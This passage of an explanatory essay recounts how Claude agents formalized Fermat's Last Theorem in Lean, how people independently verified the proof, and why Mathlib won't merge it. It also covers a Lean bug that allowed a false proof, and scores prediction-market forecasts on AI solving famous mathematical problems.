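Claude followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. It is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. (Dealing with prime exponents and the exponent 4 is enough, because a solution for n also gives a solution for any number that divides n.) One can then write down an elliptic curve, named after Gerhard Frey:

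y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

For each prime number, one can count this equation's solutions among the remainders after division by that prime. If the curve is *modular*, the counts match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Every modular form has a level, a whole number that describes which symmetries it has.

Mazur's work shows that the Frey curve's mod p representation doesn't break into smaller pieces. The method of Wiles and Taylor shows that the curve is modular. It starts from a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell about the prime 3, and switches to the prime 5 when 3 doesn't work. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then produces a related modular form of level 2. But no form of the required kind has level 2, so the solution can't exist.

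Buzzard explains in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that Claude's version of this argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. Other people had already formalized the theorem for odd "regular" primes, a case mathematicians had proved long before Wiles. The smallest irregular prime is 37, so the two results together cover every odd prime exponent.

Buzzard's own team is formalizing a different proof, which Lean's website calls a "21st century" version. It uses later ideas by Khare, Wintenberger, Kisin and others.

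### Eleven days in August

Claude's first attempts failed. Its agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Code from these attempts still makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting automatically generated lines.

The Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng then moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform that his group at Columbia University had built. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) describe how the platform lets many people's AI agents contribute to the same formalization. They compare this with Peter Scholze's earlier Liquid Tensor Experiment, which took a community of specialists about eighteen months.

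Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements, called cards, each linked to the simpler statements its proof relies on. An agent can prove a card while assuming the cards below it, so dozens of agents can work at once without any of them having to keep the whole proof in memory. Each card also has a plain-language description, so agents can find existing results. Without a shared graph, agents had been duplicating one another's work, according to Columbia's DAPLab (2026).

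The weakness of this method is that an agent may build on a false statement, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an example from the last day. An agent had approved a false lemma after arguing that one case would work. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone spent time on a proof.

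Claude was evidently no better than the traders at predicting how fast it could work. The run began on August 7, and on the morning of the fifth day the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening, which met the main part of Buzzard's challenge in the special case that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. On the tenth day, they spent a little over two hours on a step in the Langlands–Tunnell part that they had expected to take "weeks".

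The last open statement closed at 10 p.m. Eastern time on August 17, and within seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas. It has around 13 million lines, of which 2.5 million are automatically generated boilerplate.

Humans wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and no mathematics. Peng occasionally set priorities with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". However, the proof's route came from published papers, its opening steps follow Buzzard's blueprint, and Claude adapted 106 files from his project and the one on regular primes. None of the three Manifold questions requires the AI to work autonomously, so this help doesn't affect them.

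Claude produced about six billion tokens of output, where a token is a short piece of text. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that this output would cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. The estimate leaves out the text that the agents read, and Anthropic presumably pays less than its customers. Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million.

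### How people checked it

Prove2Me compiles each proof separately, so its "Proved" label didn't yet mean that the proofs fit together. About 25 minutes after the run ended, one of the Claude agents told the team to say "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check" until somebody had tested them all together.

Anthropic's team recompiled all the cards outside the platform the next morning. A day later, the team combined them into a single Lean project whose build would fail if the theorem relied on an unproved placeholder or on any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. The project also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's. A program called comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a statement in a separate reference file. Buzzard ran comparator himself and found that the code "checks out", though it took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib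 on a 96-core machine.

These checks matter because Claude also wrote most of the definitions. A bad definition of "modular" could make an intermediate theorem much weaker than its name implies. But it can't weaken the final theorem, whose statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. If Lean has checked every step, the intermediate results were strong enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, even if their names overstate what they show.

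### A false proof that fits in the margin

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. Lean had marked it with blue checkmarks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the proof was nonsense and relied on a bug.

The bug was in a function that extracts a piece of a string of text. If someone asks for a one-byte piece at a position far past the end of the text, the function should return nothing. Lean's logical definition does this, but the faster, compiled version returned the entire text. Lean's native_decide command runs compiled code and accepts the answer as a fact. Trail of Bits used both versions on the same text and so "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, can be proved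 from that contradiction.

Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had this bug, and Claude's proof was built with some of these versions, but the bug doesn't affect the proof. A result that relies on native_decide carries an extra axiom, which anyone can see by having Lean list the result's axioms. Lean lists four axioms for Trail of Bits' theorem, and Anthropic's build would have rejected it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the more dangerous part of the bug about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it, and fixed the rest within five days.

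A bug in Lean's kernel would be more serious, because it could let a false step through without adding an extra axiom. As with the Riemann proof, the usual protection is to check the proof with an independently written kernel as well, because a false proof would then pass only if both kernels had mistakes that let it through. Anthropic used nanoda, a version of the kernel written in Rust, and it accepted every declaration. The team had made small changes to speed nanoda up, but had not changed its rules for judging proofs.

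According to The Next Web, Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating by having an agent flag every line of code that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it found, and they only set up a shortcut for writing proofs. Someone exploiting a kernel bug would also not need to develop thousands of pages of number theory first. Together with nanoda's result, this evidence makes a hidden trick very unlikely.

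A forecasting question that required only a proof that "Lean accepts" might technically resolve YES on the screenshot in Trail of Bits' example. Question writers could prevent this by naming the allowed axioms and an independent checker.

### Why Mathlib won't take it

Grothenfla's question should resolve NO at the end of December, because nobody has merged the proof into Mathlib and nobody seems likely to. The proof does meet the other conditions, since it covers every exponent and follows Wiles and Taylor closely enough to cover the theorem "as originally proved", as the question requires. Buzzard's modern route might have met that last requirement less clearly.

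Size is the most obvious obstacle. Mathlib had about 2.25 million lines in April, after eight and a half years of work. At that average pace, adding 13 million more would take about 50 years. According to The Next Web, Buzzard, who helps maintain Mathlib, says the library doesn't accept reviews by AI and human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. About 3,000 proposed changes were already open.

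A shorter version might appear, since Anthropic's staff cut Alpöge's Riemann proof to less than half a percent of its original length within days. But Claude's own assessment of the Fermat proof lists other problems. More than 900 of the proof's files exceed Mathlib's length limit, compared with only two of Mathlib's own files. About two in five theorem statements in the files repeat one from another file word for word. Updating to a newer version of Lean required changes to 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. Mathlib's contribution rules also require people who submit AI-written code to understand all of it.

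The code isn't general enough either. Mathlib's maintainers want theorems in their full strength, so that people can use them for other purposes. Claude proved Mazur's, Ribet's and the other deep theorems only in the cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, and according to the project's documentation, people should not cite them as the general results. Claude suggested that people could instead use its files as a reference while writing proper Mathlib versions of the most useful parts.

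### What "accepted by the Lean community" could mean

Bailey's question is harder to decide. A strict trader could argue that the Lean community formally accepts work only through Mathlib, and that the word "officially" in the title supports this. On that reading, Claude's proof would not qualify, for the same reasons as on Grothenfla's question.

But the rules list Lean's main library, Mathlib, and a public repository as separate options. If only a merge into Mathlib counted, the repository option would be redundant. Buzzard's reply about Carleson's theorem also shows that regular Lean users treat a project as finished even when its main theorem isn't in Mathlib. "Accepted" therefore more plausibly means that people who know Lean well agree the proof is complete and correct.

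Claude's proof has that kind of acceptance. Buzzard compiled it, tested it and congratulated Anthropic on completing Wiedijk's list. The Computational Complexity post about the Navier–Stokes proof also treated the result as established, remarking that it had "hardly caused a stir". The Lean and Mathlib communities later accepted Alpöge's Riemann proof more formally, in a joint statement, but Bailey's rules don't require one. The Fermat option should resolve YES, and Bailey can wait until the end of 2028 for further endorsements.

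The same rule affects another option on the list, a Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in infinite space, which was at 17% in April. OpenAI's September proof has a Lean version and covers the official statement for infinite space with an outside force. Bailey planned to settle unclear options by their most plausible meaning when someone added them. A trader could argue that this option then meant a breakdown without an outside force, so it is less clear than the Fermat option.

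### Only part of the modularity theorem

The full modularity theorem applies to every elliptic curve whose equation has rational coefficients. Wiles and Taylor proved it for "semistable" curves, which behave fairly well at every prime. This was enough for Fermat's Last Theorem because the Frey curve is semistable. Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Diamond and Taylor proved the remaining cases by 2001. A commenter on the Manifold question had already pointed out that a project on Fermat might have no reason to include those cases.

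In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared parts of Claude's Lean code with the original papers. One AI agent looked for differences, and another checked its findings against both the papers and the code. The comparison found no mathematical error and confirmed that Claude proved modularity only for semistable curves, so the Fermat proof doesn't settle the question on the full modularity theorem.

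Asher also found that Claude defines a modular curve differently from Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. They define it geometrically, for instance by a map onto it from a certain standard curve, while Claude's definition requires only that the solution counts match a modular form's coefficients. Mathematicians know that the two definitions are equivalent, but Asher found no Lean proof of this in the code. If somebody later extends Claude's work to all curves, a trader on that question could object that this proof is missing.

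The 65% price dates from July 2025, more than a year before Claude's proof, and now looks too low. Somebody still has to formalize the difficult non-semistable cases, but they can start from a large body of working code and have until May 2029. The main risk in betting YES is that nobody will bother, because the full theorem isn't on Wiedijk's list and is much less famous than Fermat's Last Theorem.

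### What Buzzard still has to do

Claude's proof goes further than Buzzard's grant proposal in one respect, by including the 1980s results that he planned to assume. But he says it would be naive to conclude that his work is done. He also promised to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and that work continues. And he promised an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write one, and in any case the company formalized the older proof.

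He wrote that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem from the result. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof was correct, and most number theorists were completely sure. He is much more excited about papers that fewer people have checked. Some of them rely on facts that are supposedly "known to the experts" but nobody has written down, and an AI that formalizes such a paper would have to find out exactly what the paper assumes.

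Such formalizations may not always take Anthropic's resources. In a small experiment, the company's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three-primes theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Goldbach's weak conjecture, which Harald Helfgott proved in 2013, extends this to every odd number above 5. On Bailey's list in April, traders gave it a 24% chance of a Lean proof by the end of 2028.

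## How accurate the forecasts were

Stored copies show a resolution for only two of the main questions on AI and theorems: Manifold's market on an AI solving a Millennium problem by June 2025, and Metaculus' question on how many of Epoch AI's open problems AI would have solved by May 2026. Any score for the rest is provisional, because it depends on how each question should resolve given the events of 2026. Forecasters did well when the deadline was close or the rules were demanding, but badly on how soon AI would solve famous problems.

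### How the estimates moved

| Question | Site | Early estimate | Latest stored estimate | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | Metaculus | 1% (Nov 2024) | 0.8% (Jan 2025) | No solution in time |
| Same event | Manifold | 8% (Jan 2025) | 1% (Apr 2025) | Resolved NO |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | Metaculus | 40% (Nov 2024) | 38% (Nov 2025) | AI proof, Sept 2026 |
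| AI solves one by the end of 2028 | Manifold | 24% (Apr 2025) | 27% (Feb 2026) | AI proof, Sept 2026 |
| AI alone solves one and a journal publishes it | Metaculus | Oct 2039 (Nov 2024) | June 2035 (Nov 2025) | No journal version yet |
| Riemann hypothesis settled | Metaculus | 2040s (July 2026) | 2035 (Nov 2026) | Proof, Nov 2026 |
| AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | Manifold | 18% (Oct 2025) | 21% (June 2026) | AI results in July and Oct 2026 |
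| AI solves an important conjecture before 2030, in a journal | Manifold | 80% (Jan 2025) | 71% (July 2025) | Candidates, but none known to qualify |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by the end of 2028 | Manifold | 34% (May 2025) | 63% (Apr 2026) | Lean proof, Sept 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib in 2026 | Manifold | 11% (Mar 2026) | 9% (May 2026) | Not in Mathlib |
| AI solves a top-level Epoch AI problem by the end of 2027 | Manifold | 49% (Mar 2026) | 53% (June 2026) | No recorded resolution |
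| A program is an author in the *Annals* | Metaculus | May 2030 (Jan 2025) | Dec 2028 (June 2026) | Journal bars AI authors |

The estimates for the Riemann hypothesis and for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean moved clearly toward what happened, although the Fermat estimate had been even higher in October 2025. Forecasters also became more confident, correctly, that no AI would solve a Millennium problem by mid-2025 and that Fermat's Last Theorem would not be added to Mathlib in 2026. The median forecast date for a published solution by AI alone moved more than four years earlier, but all of that progress came by early 2025.

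The Metaculus forecast on the next Millennium problem barely changed, and Manifold's prices for a solution by the end of 2028 and for Epoch AI's hardest problems were also nearly flat. A copy of the 2028 market stored in May 2026 shows the same price, number of traders and trading volume as in February, so either nobody traded for three months or the copy is older than its date.

A few estimates moved away from the outcome. The price for an important conjecture fell, and so did the price on the 129 conjectures between April and June 2026, though mostly because less of the year was left. Forecasters also moved the date for a computer program in the *Annals* earlier, despite the journal's policy.

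### Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A 29% forecast of an event that happens gets (0.29 − 1)², or about 0.50.

For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* gives an average score of 0.0952 for the human crowd on 177 Metaculus questions. A forecaster would get about that score by giving a 69% probability to every event that happened and 31% to every event that didn't.

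Forecasters get the best Brier score on average by reporting the probability they believe, without exaggerating or hedging. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², where lower is better, and this is smallest when q equals p.

In January 2025, forecasters on Manifold gave an 8% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by mid-2025, and those on Metaculus gave 0.8%. Nobody solved one in time, so both groups were right to think it unlikely. Their Brier scores (squared errors, where 0 is perfect) are 0.0064 and 0.000064. The Metaculus score is a hundred times lower, but both are so close to zero that the difference would hardly affect an average over many questions.

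The logarithmic score penalizes extreme forecasts that turn out wrong more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a 50% forecast always gets 0.69. Claude's conversation about the Riemann hypothesis included two figures, 0.5% and 0.05%, the second of which was its forecast. If the event happened, the penalties would be 5.3 and 7.6. The Brier scores would be almost the same, 0.990 and 0.999, so only the logarithmic score would penalize the lower figure much more. Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1%, which limits the logarithmic penalty there to 6.9.

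Either score can be calculated for the percentages but not for the medians in the table, because a median doesn't specify how much probability the forecasters gave to 2026. Five of the percentages are below, each with the outcome that its question's rules most plausibly require.

| Forecast | Likely outcome | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat in Mathlib in 2026, 9% | NO | 0.01 | 0.09 |
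| Fermat in Lean by the end of 2028, 63% | YES | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Next Millennium problem by AI, 38% | YES | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Millennium problem by AI by the end of 2028, 27% | YES | 0.53 | 1.31 |
| One of 129 conjectures before 2027, 21% | YES | 0.62 | 1.56 |

The two Fermat forecasts scored better than a constant forecast of 50%, and the three about new proofs scored worse. Events given a 21% chance should happen about one time in five, so one of them happening doesn't by itself make the forecast a mistake. Telling poor judgment from bad luck would require many questions with independent outcomes.

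### Few forecasters, old numbers and one surge

Most of these questions had between 10 and 60 forecasters. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of a published solution by AI alone before 2030 rose from 24.6% with ten forecasters to 39.3% with fourteen, so a few newcomers may have caused much of the increase.

The amounts bet were also small. The 34% price for formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean comes from a Manifold market where ten people had traded 327 mana across seven theorems. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana, so one newcomer could have bet more than all ten traders combined.

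Traders also have little reason to correct a price if the payout is far away. In April 2026, the price on Manifold for one of the 129 conjectures being settled before 2040 was 82%. Someone who thought the true chance was 75% could have bought NO for 18 mana, with an expected payout of 25. That is a gain of 39%, but only 2.4% a year over almost fourteen years, so an error of seven points can easily persist.

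When a forecast is old, it is unclear when people held the opinions behind it. Mowshowitz raised this problem about the 2035 estimate for the Riemann hypothesis, and it applies even more to Metaculus question 236, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* By January 2025, 182 people had answered it, their combined forecast was 58%, and it no longer accepted predictions. Its low question number suggests that it is one of the site's oldest, so many of the answers may have been years out of date.

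The accuracy of these forecasts is hard to judge, mainly because many of the outcomes share a cause. On December 2, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted dozens of open problems solved in the previous few months by AI or by people relying heavily on it. A forecaster who underestimated that surge would have been wrong about Navier–Stokes, the Riemann hypothesis and the 129 conjectures together, so the questions on new proofs are closer to one test of forecasting than to several.

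### Whether the estimates fit together

In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters predicted when each of the remaining Millennium problems would be solved and, separately, when anyone would solve the next one, so the forecasts can be checked against each other. The median date was May 2052 (about 26.5 years away) for the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics, December 2059 (about 34 years) for the Riemann hypothesis, and September 2072 (about 47 years) for P versus NP.

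Suppose that each problem has a constant chance of being solved every year, that the problems are independent, and that the other three are about as hard on average as these. The annual chances then add up, and the median wait for the first solution is

1 ÷ [2 × (1/26.5 + 1/34 + 1/47)] ≈ 5.7 years.

This gives the summer of 2031. The actual forecast for the next solution was September 2031, so the two sets of estimates agree closely, even though 61 people answered one question and only 21 answered the other.

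The assumption of independence failed. At those rates, once somebody had solved Navier–Stokes, the chance that another Millennium problem would be solved within 73 days was about 2%, but Alpöge announced the Riemann proof 73 days after OpenAI's announcement. A forecaster who expected AI to improve suddenly should have expected solutions to arrive in clusters.

The forecasts about AI were less consistent with each other. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of the next solution by anyone coming before October 2028 and a 50% chance of it coming before September 2031, which implies about 36% before 2030. On isinlor's question, they gave a 38% chance that an AI would solve the next problem. Multiplying the two gives about 14% for an AI solution before 2030. But the 20 people who answered the question on AI alone gave at least 25%, even though they were also supposed to allow time for a journal to publish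 the solution. That question probably attracted people who were more optimistic about AI. The gap would also be smaller if they thought an AI might solve the second problem solved rather than the first, but few could have expected two solutions before 2030.

Question 236 fits worst. If the chance of a solution before October 2028 was 25%, the chance of one before 2028 had to be lower, yet the old forecast was 58%. The old forecast may still turn out to be better. If Metaculus accepts either of the 2026 proofs, 58% would score 0.18 (lower is better), while even 25% would score 0.56. Forecasters who had expected a human solution by then could score well for the wrong reason.

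The historical rate of solving conjectures implied a much longer wait than any of these estimates. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half remain unsolved after a century. The sample came from conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and AI Impacts warns that it is probably biased. At that rate, the first of six problems would be solved in about 17 years, around 2042. Metaculus forecasters had therefore already assumed progress roughly three times as fast as in the past.

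### What published reviews found

Todd (2026) compares eighteen months of AI forecasts with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the broadest review so far. The general public and forecasters with the best records on geopolitics underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. For mathematics, Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for an AI solving something like a Millennium problem was about 2054.

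Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027, which would score 0.86 if OpenAI's proof counts. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard problems with known answers, Todd expected AI to reach 32% by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year before that deadline and 94% by September 2026.

Another review, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, found more accurate forecasts on the same benchmark, FrontierMath. It examined a survey by the group AI Digest, in which the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The two reviews are consistent because they cover different forecasters. The AI Digest respondents tended to be early in their careers and to expect powerful AI fairly soon. Their median forecast shows that the 2025 part of the rise was predictable for people who took the recent trend seriously.

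Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions from January of that year. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. The outcome was ambiguous, although the prediction seemed to have failed after AI proved a series of theorems that summer. AI may well produce work of that quality without any paper appearing, so the verdict depends on whether the prediction was about the quality of the work or its publication.

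### Why so many estimates were too low

The easiest explanation to document is that forecasters were slow to update, most clearly in the 2035 estimate for the Riemann hypothesis. But many of the worst estimates date from 2025, before any of the news that people later failed to react to. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, with no earlier answers to update, and still badly underestimated progress. Slow updating explains why the estimates didn't improve much in 2026, but not why they were so low at the start.

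Some forecasts were low because the questions' rules were stricter than their headlines. The panel Todd joined, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has more than 330 experts and 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. One of its questions is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

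Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, who noticed that a Millennium problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution. Because of the institute's two-year rule, he gave a 2% chance that AI would solve one by the 2027 deadline. An AI did solve one well before then, but his forecast will probably still get an almost perfect score of 0.0004. Todd's 7% will also score well under the rules, if it was an answer to this same question. Mayland suspected that the rules had lowered the panel's forecasts for 2030 too.

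The wording of the questions can't fully explain how accurate the forecasts were. As Todd describes it, the survey with the 2054 median didn't depend on a prize, and the Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis didn't depend on who proved it.

The problems may have been easier than people thought. This is quite convincing for the cycle double cover conjecture, which has a three-page proof from known methods. It is also somewhat convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, because most serious mathematicians would never have attempted it, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*. A century and a half without a proof is weaker evidence that a problem is hard if few people were willing to spend years on it. Häggström considers this explanation mostly an excuse. He quotes the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who accepts that the Riemann hypothesis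 may have been easier than expected, but thinks people should then worry that finding far more efficient AI algorithms is also easier than expected.

Early successes could also give a misleading impression of AI's ability, because if AI companies try hundreds of problems, the ones they solve will tend to be the easy ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis because people had named it in advance as the warning sign. That is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, though a famous problem can still suit AI unusually well.

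Mathematics might suit AI partly because a computer can check the answers. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* points out that in board games and video games, where a program gets automatic feedback, researchers needed relatively little effort to build systems better than any human. Forecasters seem to have given this more weight for formalization than for discovery. In August 2026, 140 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* gave a 95.8% chance that AI would be able to convert any published proof into a form a computer can verify before 2030. Even so, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* notes that people had expected that formalization to take years.

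Forecasters most clearly underestimated how quickly better benchmark scores would lead to new mathematics. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas, and was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 was good evidence for a wait of more than three months.

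A few people foresaw the jump. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, according to Mayland. That would have been the middle of 2026, and another company's AI solved one in September 2026. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also predicted the progress in mathematics, a forecast Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

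Hassabis and Schmidt could easily have been wrong, and people with a stake in AI often exaggerate. Mayland considered whether to believe Hassabis the biggest factor in his forecast, which was 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. As a rough correction, Todd suggests that when an AI company's leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to eighteen.
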